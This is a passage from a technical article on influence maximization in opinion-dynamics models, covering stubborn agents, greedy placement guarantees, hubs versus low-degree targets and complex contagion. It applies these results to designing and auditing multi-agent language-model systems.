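Changing the opposition or the deadline changes the best position, even on five nodes. The table adds two cases to the path example. In the first, the opponent stays at position 1 and the other agents start at 0. Each ordinary agent adopts its neighbours' average in every round, and the discussion stops after three rounds. The second case has no opponent, but every ordinary agent has a prior of 0 and a susceptibility of two thirds. The last three columns give simpler measures for comparison.

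| Position held at 1 | Opponent at 1, settled | Opponent at 1, after three rounds | Priors only, settled | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (opponent) | (opponent) | 1.64 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | **4.00** | 2.13 | 2.33 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.75 | **2.43** | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | **2.88** | 2.33 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

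With unlimited time, position 2 is best because it shields everyone from the opponent. After three rounds, though, its effect has barely reached the far end of the path, and position 4 is best. The agent at position 5 reads only position 4 and converts at once, and position 3 is only one step away. When the opposition comes from everyone's priors, the middle is best because influence fades at each step and has the shortest distances to travel from there.

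To determine which position is strongest, a designer has to know where the opposing stubborn agents are and how many rounds the system runs. If the number of rounds is fixed, it is better to apply the update rule that many times than to use the equilibrium formula.

### When a simpler measure is good enough

Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality are calculated from the network alone, so they don't depend on where the opponents are. Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. In the table, it is scaled so that the highest score is 1.

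Degree is the easiest measure to calculate, and it gives each agent's exact share in the consensus when nobody is stubborn. With stubborn agents, it is a rough guide. In networks of 50 agents and 200 links, Baumann and colleagues found that a group generally followed a lone stubborn agent more closely if that agent had more links. But results for agents with different degrees often overlapped, though less so in a network with 500 links.

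Degree, the number of links an agent has, should work best in large, well-connected networks without bottlenecks. In *Harmonic influence in large-scale networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues describe networks in which a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point long before it reaches a stubborn agent. Almost all ordinary agents then settle at nearly the same opinion. Which stubborn agent the walk reaches first depends mainly on how easy each is to reach, and degree is a reasonable guide to that.

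The guide fails when a bottleneck divides the network. If the links between two well-connected halves are negligible compared with the stubborn agents' own links, nearly everyone adopts the opinion of the stubborn agent in their own half, under some further conditions. Extra links inside one half do little to change opinions in the other.

Betweenness is more useful for finding positions near bottlenecks. The earlier mapping example had two groups of five joined by one extra agent, which had the lowest degree and the highest betweenness. If an opponent occupies a position in the first group that has no link to this connector, the strongest position is the first group's member that does have one, with a harmonic influence of 8.5. The connector scores 6.7, its contact in the other group scores 6.0, and everyone else scores 5.5. Betweenness identifies the same top three but wrongly ranks the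 connector first, with 25 against 24 for each contact, because it doesn't account for which group the opponent is in.

The case for eigenvector centrality is the weakest. It agrees with the priors-only column of the table, but that is one small example with opposition spread evenly over the group. Vassio and colleagues compared it with harmonic influence in three random networks containing opponents. Its rankings were off by an average of 1.9 places in the network of 15 nodes, and by 18.7 and 9.1 places in the two networks of 500. An average error of 19 places in 500 is tolerable for drawing up a list of candidates but too large for choosing a single node.

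The simpler measures are useful when a network is too large for exact calculation, or when nobody yet knows where the opposition will come from. An auditor with a map of a few hundred nodes and a list of likely opponents has little reason to use them instead of the exact calculation.

### Speed and the case for hubs

Ghaderi and Srikant study how fast a group settles. The gap between current and settled opinions shrinks by at least a constant factor λ per round, and they define the convergence time as

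T = 1 / (1 − λ)

which is roughly the number of rounds that the gap takes to fall to a third of its size. In their basic model, an ordinary agent gives no weight to its own current opinion. In a star of six with a stubborn hub, the leaves therefore convert in one round and T is 1. With a stubborn leaf, λ is √(4/5), or 0.89, and T is about 9.5.

A star with a stubborn hub is the fastest arrangement because the hub has many readers and they read nothing except the hub. In a complete network of six, a stubborn agent also has five readers, but T is 5 because those readers keep averaging with one another. As the group grows, T stays constant in the star but rises in proportion to the group's size in the complete network.

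For general networks, Ghaderi and Srikant prove an upper limit when the stubborn agents never move:

T ≤ 2 × longest distance × bottleneck × highest ordinary degree

The longest distance is the number of links from the most remote ordinary agent to its nearest stubborn agent. The bottleneck is the largest number of shortest routes, from ordinary agents to their nearest stubborn agents, that share a single link. The last term is the highest degree among the agents that are still ordinary.

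Their case for placing stubborn agents at high-degree nodes follows from this limit. Distances in social networks are already short, so the limit's other two terms matter more. When a few nodes have very many links and most have few, making the largest hubs stubborn removes them from the ordinary agents, which cuts the last term sharply. It also puts many agents one step from a stubborn source, which relieves the bottleneck. Making a low-degree node at the end of a crowded link stubborn helps only with the bottleneck, and by a factor no greater than that node's degree.

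Ghaderi and Srikant present this as a heuristic that still needs a rigorous proof, and the upper limit it relies on can be very loose. For the stubborn leaf in the star of six, the limit is 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100, about ten times the true value. A smaller upper limit also does not guarantee a smaller T. The argument concerns only speed, so it is no reason to prefer a hub if the group has time to settle and an opponent sits somewhere else.

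The argument also assumes that the hub itself is made stubborn. *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (Brede, Restocchi and Stein, 2018) shows that, in the voter model, giving an ordinary hub one more fixed source to read works much more slowly. If the hub of a large star has k leaves and one outside source fixed at 1, and everyone starts at 0, the average opinion after time t is approximately 1 − e^(−t/2k), where each agent updates once per unit of time on average.

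With 50 leaves, the average reaches only about 0.1 after ten units of time. In simulations with a rival source, linking to low-degree nodes worked better over short periods, and linking to hubs worked better only over long ones. An orchestrator that reads fifty reports will therefore respond slowly to a reference document added as a fifty-first source, while a fixed rule that determines the orchestrator's own output reaches every worker in the next round.

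## Choosing several positions together

Harmonic influence scores one position at a time. A designer with two anchors to place can waste the second by taking the top two positions from the ranking, because two strong positions often influence the same agents.

### A path with opponents at both ends

Seven agents stand in a row, numbered 1 to 7, with opponents at 0 in positions 1 and 7. As on the path of five, opinions change in equal steps from one stubborn agent to the next. Holding position 2 at 1 gives positions 2 to 6 opinions of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 3. Holding position 4 at 1 instead gives them opinions of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which also add up to 3. Positions 3, 5 and 6 give the same total, so all five positions tie.

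Pairs of positions do not tie:

| Steps between the anchors | Pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 and 6 | 5 |

Every agent between two anchors settles at 1, and the total rises by half a point for each extra step between the anchors. Anchors at positions 2 and 6 give the highest possible total because they cut both opponents off from everyone else. Two neighbouring anchors give a total of only 3.5, half a point more than a single anchor.

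### Diminishing returns

Position 6 adds 3 to the total when there are no other anchors. It adds 2 if position 2 already has an anchor, 1.5 if positions 2 and 3 have them, and 0.5 if positions 2, 3 and 5 do. A score is submodular if it always behaves like this, so that a new position never gains more when more positions are already in place. In symbols, let f be the score, S a set of positions, T a larger set that contains S, and v a position outside T. Then

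f(S with v) − f(S) ≥ f(T with v) − f(T)

The score on the path is also monotone, which means that adding an anchor never lowers it.

*Targeting Influence in a Harmonic Opinion Model* (Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues, 2024) proves that the group's total opinion has both properties in the averaging model, on any network where everyone can reach everyone else. The proof uses the random walks that give each agent's settled opinion. A new anchor helps by intercepting walks that would otherwise end at an opponent. On the path without anchors, a walk from position 4 passes through position 6 before it ends with probability 3/5, so an anchor there would raise agent 4's opinion by 0.6. An anchor at position 2 intercepts some of the same walks, so adding one at position 6 afterwards raises agent 4's opinion by only 0.4.

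This argument works for each agent separately, so returns still diminish if the designer gives some agents more weight than others, such as the orchestrator that writes the final answer. It also works if the discussion stops after a fixed number of rounds, because an anchor intercepts short walks in the same way. But the anchors must be at the top of the opinion scale. An anchor at 0.6 would pull down an agent at 0.8, and the score would no longer be monotone.

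### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts with the best single position, then repeatedly adds whichever position raises the total most until it runs out of anchors. On the path of seven, its result depends on how it breaks the first tie. If it starts with position 2, it adds position 6 and reaches a total of 5. If it starts with the middle, it adds position 2 or 6 and reaches only 4, so it needs a third anchor to get to 5.

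That is 80% of the best total. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published a proof that for any monotone submodular score that is never negative, such as this one, the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total for the same number of positions.

The reasoning is short. Suppose the best set has k positions. Adding all of them to the current set would close the gap between the current total and the best one. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it. The greedy algorithm picks a position that does at least as well. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/k or better at each step, and after k steps

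greedy total ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × best total

For two anchors the bracket equals 75%, which is 3.75 on the path, and it falls towards 63% as k grows.

A designer can often improve a greedy answer by trying each unused position in place of each chosen one. On the path, swapping position 4 for the free end raises the total from 4 to 5.

### From viral marketing to stubborn agents

The general problem is called influence maximization, and it came from marketing. Domingos and Richardson asked which customers a company should win over first if it wants a product to spread by word of mouth. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, turned this into a problem of choosing k people so that the expected number of eventual adopters is as large as possible. They worked with two models:

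- In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to convert each neighbour, with a fixed probability for each link.
- In the linear threshold model, each person draws a random threshold and adopts once the total weight of their adopting neighbours reaches it.

Finding the best set is NP-hard in both models, which means that an efficient exact method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. For example, if every link succeeds with certainty, each candidate reaches a fixed list of people, and deciding whether k lists can cover everybody is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The expected number of adopters is submodular in both models, so the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to find a set with at least about 63% of the best set's expected adopters. The exact guarantee is slightly lower because the algorithm has to estimate each total by simulation.

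Kempe and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, with up to 30 starting positions. In the linear threshold model, it reached about 18% more people than choosing those with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists were clustered together, so targeting all of them added little. The overlap was even clearer in the cascade model with a 10% chance of spreading across each link. The first well-chosen physicist reached almost a quarter of the network, and adding those with the next most links made practically no difference. With more than 12 positions, choosing people at random worked better than ranking them by links or by distance.

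These models leave out adopters changing back and campaigns against the product, the two things that matter most for stubborn agents. Yildiz and colleagues (2013) moved the placement problem to the voter model, where ordinary agents keep switching and the aim is to shift their long-run expected opinions. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (Hunter and Zaman, 2022, final version) describes this line of work as generally relying on diminishing returns and a greedy search.

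Boyd and colleagues study the same contest in the averaging model. Opponents already hold some positions, and the designer converts a fixed number of ordinary agents into stubborn ones to raise the average opinion. The designer can treat several rival opinions as a single opponent at 0. The greedy guarantee of 1 − 1/e applies, but Boyd and colleagues prove that getting arbitrarily close to the best result is NP-hard.

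The proof uses networks in which every agent has three ordinary neighbours and also reads one opponent. If the chosen anchors touch every link between neighbours, each remaining agent reads three anchors and one opponent, and its opinion settles at 3/4. If the anchors miss some links, the agents at both ends of a missed link settle at 11/16 or less. An algorithm that always came close enough to the best total could distinguish these cases, which is NP-hard. Expected opinions in the voter model obey the same equations, so the hardness result and the guarantee also apply to it.

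All of this takes the opponents' positions as given. Boyd and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong if an opponent chooses second. In a ring where each agent reads only the one before it, the second player can take the position right after the first player's agent and win every agent except that one.

### Choosing who reads an anchor

Hunter and Zaman instead add one new stubborn agent to the network and choose which k ordinary agents should read it. This is closer to what a designer does with a reference document, since the readers keep their other sources and can still disagree with the document. The mean opinion is again monotone and submodular, so the greedy guarantee holds. They give no formal hardness result for this version, but they note that choosing all k readers at once is difficult in a large network.

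For their proof they derive the gain from adding a single reader. In the notation of the equilibrium formula, let N be the matrix (I − Q11)⁻¹. Then the group's total opinion rises by

gain from reader k = w × (1 − x_k) × C_k / (1 + w × N_kk)

- x_k is the reader's opinion before it sees the new source.
- w is the weight it gives the new source, relative to a weight of 1 for all its existing sources together.
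- C_k is the sum of column k of N, which measures how far the whole group moves when something nudges agent k.
- N_kk is the part of that effect that comes back to agent k itself.

So a good reader currently disagrees with the anchor and strongly influences others. A reader that already agrees adds nothing, however influential it is.

On the path of seven, suppose each chosen reader gives half its weight to the new document, so that w = 1. This breaks the five-way tie. Position 4 is now the best single reader, with a gain of 2.25, compared with 2.18 for positions 3 and 5 and 1.88 for positions 2 and 6. But the best pair is still 2 and 6, the two worst single readers, with a total of 3.33. The greedy algorithm misses this pair because it starts with position 4, then adds position 2 or 6 to reach 3.10.

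### Objectives without diminishing returns

The guarantee applies to the total or average opinion. Designers often care about other quantities, such as how many agents are confident enough to act, and that number can behave quite differently.

In the earlier example of converting agents on the path of seven, suppose an agent acts only if its opinion is above 0.7. Converting position 2 alone makes two agents act, those at positions 2 and 3. Converting position 6 alone also makes two act. Converting both makes all five act, so the second conversion adds three agents where the first added two. Hunter and Zaman prove the general point with a longer path, so the 63% guarantee does not cover this objective.

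In some cases the greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing its first position. Suppose a release needs approval from all five reviewers. Winning over just one doesn't get the release approved, so every first choice shows zero gain. Kempe and colleagues use a similar all-or-nothing condition to show that when people adopt at fixed, known thresholds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result unless P = NP. Their guarantee for the linear threshold model holds only because the thresholds there are random and the score averages over them.

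Meeting a threshold objective can also require giving a source to far fewer agents than raising the mean does. One of Hunter and Zaman's tests is a path with 50 ordinary agents between a stubborn agent at 0 and another at 1. Initially, 25 agents are above 0.5. Giving one extra source at 1 to the agent next to the stubborn agent at 0 lifts all 50 above 0.5, although that agent reaches only 0.505. Raising the mean from 0.5 to 0.988 requires giving the source to nine agents. An auditor should therefore choose the objective before comparing sets, because the number of agents needed depends heavily on it.

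Variance, a measure of how spread out the opinions are, is not even monotone. On the same path, Hunter and Zaman add an agent at 0 and give it more readers, starting from the end that already leans towards 0. Variance rises at first because the first few readers pull the low opinions further from the high ones, then falls as later readers move everyone's opinion towards 0. A designer who wants reviewers to keep a range of views can't assume that adding anchors will always change the spread in the same direction.

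### Tests on Twitter networks

Hunter and Zaman also ran their method on two networks of Twitter users. One had 104,755 people who had tweeted about Brexit, joined by 18.5 million follower links. The other had 40,456 people who had tweeted about the Gilets Jaunes protests in France, with 2.3 million links. A neural network scored each user's opinion from their tweets, and anyone whose average was within 0.1 of either extreme counted as stubborn. That left 81,043 ordinary users in the first network and 38,483 in the second.

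They first checked the model by predicting ordinary users' opinions from the stubborn users' opinions alone. The predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured opinions in both networks. This is good evidence that the equation describes who believes what, but weaker evidence of influence, because people also tend to follow accounts they already agree with, which would produce a correlation even if nobody ever changed their mind.

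They then added a stubborn agent that posted as often as the average ordinary user and compared four ways of choosing its readers: the greedy algorithm, harmonic influence, number of followers and posting rate. The greedy algorithm raised the mean opinion most in both networks. Harmonic influence came second and posting rate last. The mean rose quickly as the first hundred or so readers were added and more slowly after that.

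The results for the number of users above 0.5 were less uniform. With 100 readers, the greedy algorithm moved 1,197 Brexit users above 0.5, but only 403 Gilets Jaunes users. Hunter and Zaman suspect that this is because 73.7% of ordinary users in the French network were already above 0.5, compared with 7.4% in the Brexit network. In the French network, harmonic influence caught up with the greedy algorithm as the number of readers grew. It also overtook the greedy algorithm when they tried to maximise variance in a sample of 2,000 Brexit users. The greedy algorithm has no guarantee for either of these objectives.

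All these shifts are calculated from the equilibrium formula. Nobody released the agent on Twitter, so the tests compare ways of choosing readers within the model but do not show that real users would have moved this far.

### Matching the method to the size of the network

A plain greedy search recalculates the equilibrium for every candidate at every step. Choosing 100 readers out of 100,000 users takes about 10 million of these calculations, and Hunter and Zaman report that one can take over a second in a network of hundreds of thousands of nodes. They therefore ranked everybody by harmonic influence once and considered only the top 1,000 at each step. By their formula, this cuts the work to about 300,000 calculations, most of them for the initial ranking. They also ran several hundred calculations in parallel. However, this method never considers a good reader outside the top 1,000.

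Diminishing returns also reduce the computation needed. A candidate's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so its gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now. If that earlier gain is below the best gain found in the current step, the algorithm can skip the candidate without changing its choice. This shortcut is safe for the mean opinion but not for the number of agents whose opinions are above a threshold.

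For networks of up to several thousand nodes, the gain formula makes most of this unnecessary. Inverting one matrix gives N, which is enough to calculate the gain from every candidate at once. After each choice, a standard update adjusts N without another inversion. The same approach works for converting agents outright, where the gain is (1 − x_k) × C_k / N_kk. Memory limits this approach in larger networks, since N for the 81,043 ordinary Brexit users would fill about 50 gigabytes.

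Boyd and colleagues instead let the designer spread a fixed amount of pull towards 1 over all the agents in any proportions, which turns the choice into a smooth problem with a single best solution. The algorithm then converts the agent with the largest share and repeats. Computation for each anchor grows with the cube of the number of nodes, compared with the fourth power for their plain greedy search. On a grid of 121 agents with an opponent in the centre, the method correctly picked a neighbour of the opponent. But the answer depends on how strong the pull is set. When it was very strong, the method concentrated on isolating the opponents and gave little weight to the rest of the network.

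Most systems of language-model agents are far too small to need any of these methods. The number of ways to choose k positions out of n is

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

The complaints system with eight sources has 28 pairs and 56 triples. A system with 40 nodes has 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and 91,390 sets of four. At a millisecond per set, a computer can score all the sets of four in about a minute and a half. With 100 nodes, scoring the 161,700 triples takes under three minutes, but scoring the 75 million sets of five takes about 21 hours. A practitioner with a small system should therefore score every set instead of using the greedy algorithm.

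Enumeration finds the best set for the map under any objective, including those for which the greedy algorithm has no guarantee. It can also leave out sets the designer can't use, for example because two of the documents have the same owner. The most useful output is often the list of near-best sets. If the measured weights are uncertain by 10% and a dozen sets score within 2% of the top, the model can't reliably rank them, and the designer can choose the one that is easiest to maintain or protect.

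## Checking whether a hub is the best position

Ghaderi and Srikant's case for high-degree nodes assumes that the hub itself becomes stubborn. Designers can't always arrange that, because an orchestrator may need to stay free to revise its conclusions. The designer can then only give it one more document to read, and the rule "take the hub" is much less reliable.

### Holding a node and persuading it

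Holding a node means fixing its output, for example with a rule that sets an orchestrator's decision regardless of what its workers report. Persuading a node means adding a source to those it already reads. *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) describes research on both. Some studies turn chosen nodes into zealots, while others let an outside controller build links to nodes that remain ordinary.

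A hub's many links make it valuable to control but hard to persuade. If a hub has 100 neighbours and weighs all its links equally, one added link supplies 1/101 of its input, or about 1%, compared with 1/5 for a node with 4 neighbours. To supply 1/5 of the hub's input, the new source would need the weight of 25 ordinary links.

A node in an influence graph is worth controlling if it has many outgoing arrows, but many incoming arrows make it hard to persuade. An orchestrator is a hub with many of both. Attackers also find it hard to persuade, because a false statement in one worker's report competes with everything else the orchestrator reads. A policy document has only outgoing arrows, so other nodes can't influence it, but anyone who can edit it effectively controls it.

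The figure of 1/101 depends on equal weights, but a language model may give one confident document more weight than twenty routine reports. If the weight of the new arrow has been measured, an auditor should use the measured value.

### Agents that return to their own view

Agents strongly attached to their own view make hubs even harder to persuade. Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Resisting Influence*, studied this in a voter model where every agent has a native state of 0 and a controller wants to move the group to 1. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies one of its sources with probability 1 − q. With probability q, it instead reverts to 0. The controller counts as one extra source for each node it targets.

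Once the averages settle, each agent's probability of being at 1 is

u = (1 − q) × average of what the agent reads

This is the averaging model with a prior of 0 and a susceptibility of 1 − q. If all the other influences are at 0, the effect of persuading a node is also easy to split into two parts:

total from persuading a node = node's own settled opinion × total from holding it at 1

A hub has a small first factor but a large second one. The table applies the equation to one of the study's examples, a star with 15 leaves, and also gives the totals for holding a node. Each figure is the sum of all 16 agents' settled opinions.

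| q | Hold the hub | Hold a leaf | Persuade the hub | Persuade a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.50 | 4.34 | **3.39** | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.50 | 1.35 | **0.35** | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

Holding the hub is better than holding a leaf at every value of q, but persuading the hub is better only when q is below about ½. In a very large star, with s = 1 − q, persuading the hub gives a total of about s²/(1 − s²) and persuading a leaf gives about s/(2(1 − s²)), so the two are equal at s = ½. Neither formula depends on the number of leaves, because each extra leaf gives the hub another reader but also makes the hub's opinion harder to change.

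Reversion acts like an opponent at 0 who pushes on every node in proportion to how much that node reads. At q = ½, this opponent has as much weight as all the node's other sources combined. The controller's single link has the same weight at every node, so it makes up the smallest share of the input at the nodes with the most neighbours.

Brede, Restocchi and Stein found the same switch in simulated networks of 1,000 nodes, where a few nodes had many links and most had few. They started with random targets and kept swapping them for better ones until no swap helped. At low q, the best set always included the largest hubs. Above a critical value of q, the best set suddenly excluded them, and at high q it consisted of the lowest-degree nodes. The range of q in which hubs were best shrank when hubs linked mainly to other hubs, because a hub surrounded by stubborn neighbours is even harder to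 move. The range grew when hubs linked mainly to low-degree nodes, as an orchestrator does.

In the range where low-degree nodes are best, though, no placement moves the average opinion much. In an example with 100 nodes and 10 targets, the best placement brought the average opinion to 0.72 at q = 0.01 but only to 0.034 at q = 0.5.

Language models seem to fall on both sides of the switch, since the average slopes that Liu and colleagues measured correspond to values of q from 0.39 to 0.68. For a designer who can only add a source to a star-shaped system, the choice between the orchestrator and a worker may therefore depend on the agents' model.

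### How the budget changes the answer

Brede, Restocchi and Stein let the controller either target a node or leave it alone. Romero Moreno and colleagues let it divide a budget in any proportions, and gave some agents a bias against its opinion. The bias, b, is the probability that an agent refuses to copy that opinion when it meets it. Biased agents are slower to join the controller's side but leave it as readily as anyone else. (An agent with b = 1 can never join, so any budget spent on persuading it is wasted.)

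In a large complete network, let ρ be the share of biased agents. Let a be the average weight that the budget buys with each agent, relative to the weight of all the agent's other sources. Biased agents should get more than unbiased ones as long as b is below

b* = 1 − 1 / (1 + a/ρ)²

Suppose a fifth of the agents are biased. With a = 0.05, the switch happens at a bias of 0.36, and above about 0.42 the biased agents should get nothing. With a = 0.2, the switch happens at 0.75. A small budget has more effect on agents who are easy to move. A large budget soon brings those agents close to 1, where more spending on them adds little, so the rest should go to agents who are harder to move.

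The same reasoning applies to hubs, which are also difficult to move. Romero Moreno and colleagues studied networks of 5,000 nodes, with the average budget per node set at a sixteenth of the average number of links. At a bias of 0.3, the best plan favoured hubs among both the biased and the unbiased agents. At 0.5, biased hubs got nothing, but unbiased hubs were still better targets than other unbiased agents. At 0.9, unbiased hubs got nothing either. Stubbornness in one part of a network can therefore make hubs elsewhere poor targets.

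The best targets also depend on the time available, so Brede and colleagues studied schedules that start with the lowest-degree nodes and move up towards the hubs.

For a team of agents, this suggests giving a single reference document to the workers who read little else. Adding it to the orchestrator's reading makes sense once the designer can give it substantial weight, for instance by cutting down the other reports.

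### Whether hubs start large cascades

Marketing researchers have long debated whether a few well-connected people start most trends. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the idea with simulations of 10,000 people. They used a threshold model, in which a person adopts once a certain fraction of their contacts have adopted. The average threshold was 0.18. Each simulation started with one adopter and counted how many others followed. "Influentials" were the 10% of people who influenced the most others.

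When people influenced three others on average, an influential directly influenced about six but started cascades barely larger than an average person's. The adoption threshold of 0.18 explains much of this. Someone with five contacts adopts after one of them does, because 1/5 is above the threshold, but someone with six needs two. In this model, people who influence many others also have many contacts who influence them, so they tend to be harder to influence. Watts and Dodds conclude that large cascades mostly depend on a critical mass of easily influenced people who influence one another. Almost anybody can start a cascade if the network has this critical mass, but nobody can otherwise.

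Watts and Dodds also looked for, and found, conditions that favour hubs. Influentials did much better in a network where the most influential person reached 119 others, about 40 times the average. When links were just dense enough for large cascades to happen, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. Watts and Dodds doubted that such a network was realistic, because they knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. They also left out mass media. But a reference document can easily have 100 readers, and it is closer to mass media than to a well-connected person.

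Like the earlier threshold models, this one has no rival campaign, so a hub's ability to shield its readers from an opponent has no effect. Watts and Dodds also note that influentials may be costly to find and recruit. A designer who already has a map of the network can find the hubs without searching, so even a modest advantage may be worth taking.

Evidence suggests that real hubs lose influence with distance. *Influential Networks* (Centola, 2019) describes news stories that spread well from people with over 100,000 followers to those followers, but faded quickly among the followers' own followers. This loss of influence matters less in a system where nearly every agent reads the orchestrator directly.

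### Hubs when everyone has another source

Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, add a source that reaches everybody. In each round of their simulation, a person who has not yet adopted does so with probability

α + β × fraction of contacts who have adopted

where α is the strength of advertising and β is the strength of word of mouth. They compared starting with the person of highest betweenness and starting with a random person, in networks of 1,000 people.

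With no advertising and strong word of mouth, the central start reached half the network more than twice as fast. Rossman and Fisher then raised the strength of advertising, α, towards a maximum that gives a 50% chance of reaching everyone within 100 rounds. The central start's advantage fell sharply at the first step, 0.26% of the maximum, and had almost vanished above 3%. The advantage collapsed in the same way in two email networks and in a Twitter network of 532,325 users, although it was larger there to begin with.

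If the maximum advertising level is the one that reaches all 1,000 people within 100 rounds on its own, it gives each person about a 7% chance of adopting per round. At 0.26% of that level, advertising produces one new adopter roughly every five or six rounds. Each is a new starting point somewhere else in the network, so after a few of them, the first adopter's position hardly matters.

This is a good reason for the designer to put a rule in every agent's instructions where possible, instead of relying on an orchestrator to pass it on. It is a weaker argument against hubs in general, because an advertisement that everybody reads is itself the largest hub in an influence graph. Replacing the orchestrator with a universal instruction moves the point of capture to whoever can edit that instruction.

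The result also concerns only the speed of adoption, since everyone in the simulation eventually adopts. The advertising pushes agents in the same direction as the hub does. Outside influence that opposes the hub, like the priors in the earlier star, does not cancel the effect of position. Rossman and Fisher note that with several starting points, careful targeting has a much smaller advantage over random choice, but advertising reduces that advantage less.

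### Behaviours that need several confirming contacts

Hubs have a more serious problem when agents want confirmation. Sociologists call a behaviour a complex contagion if people adopt it only after several of their contacts have. If each leaf of a star needs two contacts to adopt first, a stubborn hub converts nobody, because it is only one contact, however many leaves read it.

*Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* (Guilbeault and Centola, 2021) proposes a measure for this case, called complex centrality. It is based on bridges between the circles of contacts around two people. A bridge's width is the number of people in the second circle who either belong to the first circle or have a link into it. A behaviour that needs three contacts can cross only bridges at least three people wide. A person's complex centrality is the average length of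 the shortest chains of wide enough bridges from their circle to everyone else, counting anyone the behaviour can't reach as zero. A high score means the behaviour can travel a long way.

One study used 74 friendship networks from American schools to simulate behaviours that a student adopted only after two to six contacts had done so. Each run started with one chosen student and just enough of that student's friends to reach the required number. Students with the highest complex centrality started significantly larger cascades than those with the highest degree, betweenness or eigenvector centrality. The choice of student made no difference when one contact was enough, because the behaviour then reached everyone, and behaviours that needed more than six contacts hardly spread.

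Guilbeault and Centola also used records of a microfinance programme in 43 Indian villages. Local leaders introduced the programme, and complex centrality was the only measure that identified which of their households had neighbours who were more likely to join than the baseline. The data were observational, so the households may have differed in other ways, although the result held after controls for wealth and similar factors.

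In *The Influence “Paradox”*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) find that hubs can be worse starting points when they hold more of the network's links. They simulated 100 people with an average of seven links and an adoption threshold of 15%, and started the behaviour with the ten best-connected. Everyone adopted it in a random network, but adoption stopped at just over 50% in a network with the same number of links, most of them concentrated on a few people. The hubs reached many people on the edge of the network, but those people had too few links to one another to reinforce the behaviour.

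They compared this with a trial in Honduran villages, where health workers had given the best-connected 5% of residents a product to promote, either chlorine for drinking water or multivitamins. Chlorine use was harder to spread, and uptake was lower in villages where links were more concentrated. Vitamin uptake showed no such pattern. Only nine villages tested each product this way, so other differences between the villages could explain the contrast.

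The simulations also support hubs under some conditions. According to Hsiao and Christakis's regression, concentrating the links increases the advantage of hubs over random starting points when the threshold is below about 12%, and reduces it above that. So the argument against hubs applies only if agents wait for confirmation, which is hard to tell from the outside. *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* reports that groups can shift from one kind of spread to the other even when every member follows a simple linear rule with no threshold.

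A tester can check for a threshold by showing an agent one, two and then three sources that agree, and looking for a jump in its response. Liu and colleagues found a roughly linear response in the models they tested, which counts against a sharp threshold for questions of that kind. But an agent that approves payments only after two independent checks has a threshold by design.

A threshold reverses the advice for placing several anchors. In the averaging model, a second anchor adds little if it has the same readers as the first. But when each reader needs two confirmations, two anchors achieve nothing unless they share readers.

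### When the centre should keep some randomness

All these studies assume that somebody knows which opinion to spread. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied a problem whose answer the participants did not know. They placed people in networks of 20 and gave them five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Participants saw only their neighbours' colours. The experiment involved 4,000 people in 230 sessions.

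In some sessions, three programs replaced three players. The programs chose whichever colour reduced conflicts with their neighbours, except that some versions picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis put them at the best-connected positions, the least connected positions or random ones. Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only 10% randomness at the best-connected positions clearly helped. Groups with that combination solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for groups of people alone, and the median time fell from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds.

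The randomness helped because groups often got stuck with a conflict when no single player could improve matters by changing colour. Central programs with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts but made the remaining deadlocks last longer. With 30% randomness, they broke deadlocks but created too many new conflicts. An occasional random choice by a central program also led the people around it to try something different. Only 20 sessions tested each combination, so the best level of randomness is uncertain. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) also reports a benefit from randomness when all the players are artificial.

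In another 20 sessions of the same experiment, Shirado and Christakis worked out a full solution in advance and fixed the three central nodes at their colours in that solution. These groups did about as well as those with slightly random programs, with no significant difference. A stubborn hub can therefore work well when its designers already know a right answer. An orchestrator for an open research question rarely knows one, so it should sometimes send a worker to try an approach that looks second best.

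### A checklist for the hub rule

The conditions on budget, time and attachment to priors matter mainly when the designer is persuading a node. The other conditions can also matter for a held node.

| Condition | Favours a hub | Favours another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The designer can fix the hub's output | The designer can only add one source to many: try nodes that read little else |
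| Attachment to priors | Weak | Strong: try low-degree nodes |
| Budget | Large compared with the hub's other sources | Small: try agents that are easy to move |
| Time | Many rounds | Few rounds: try low-degree nodes |
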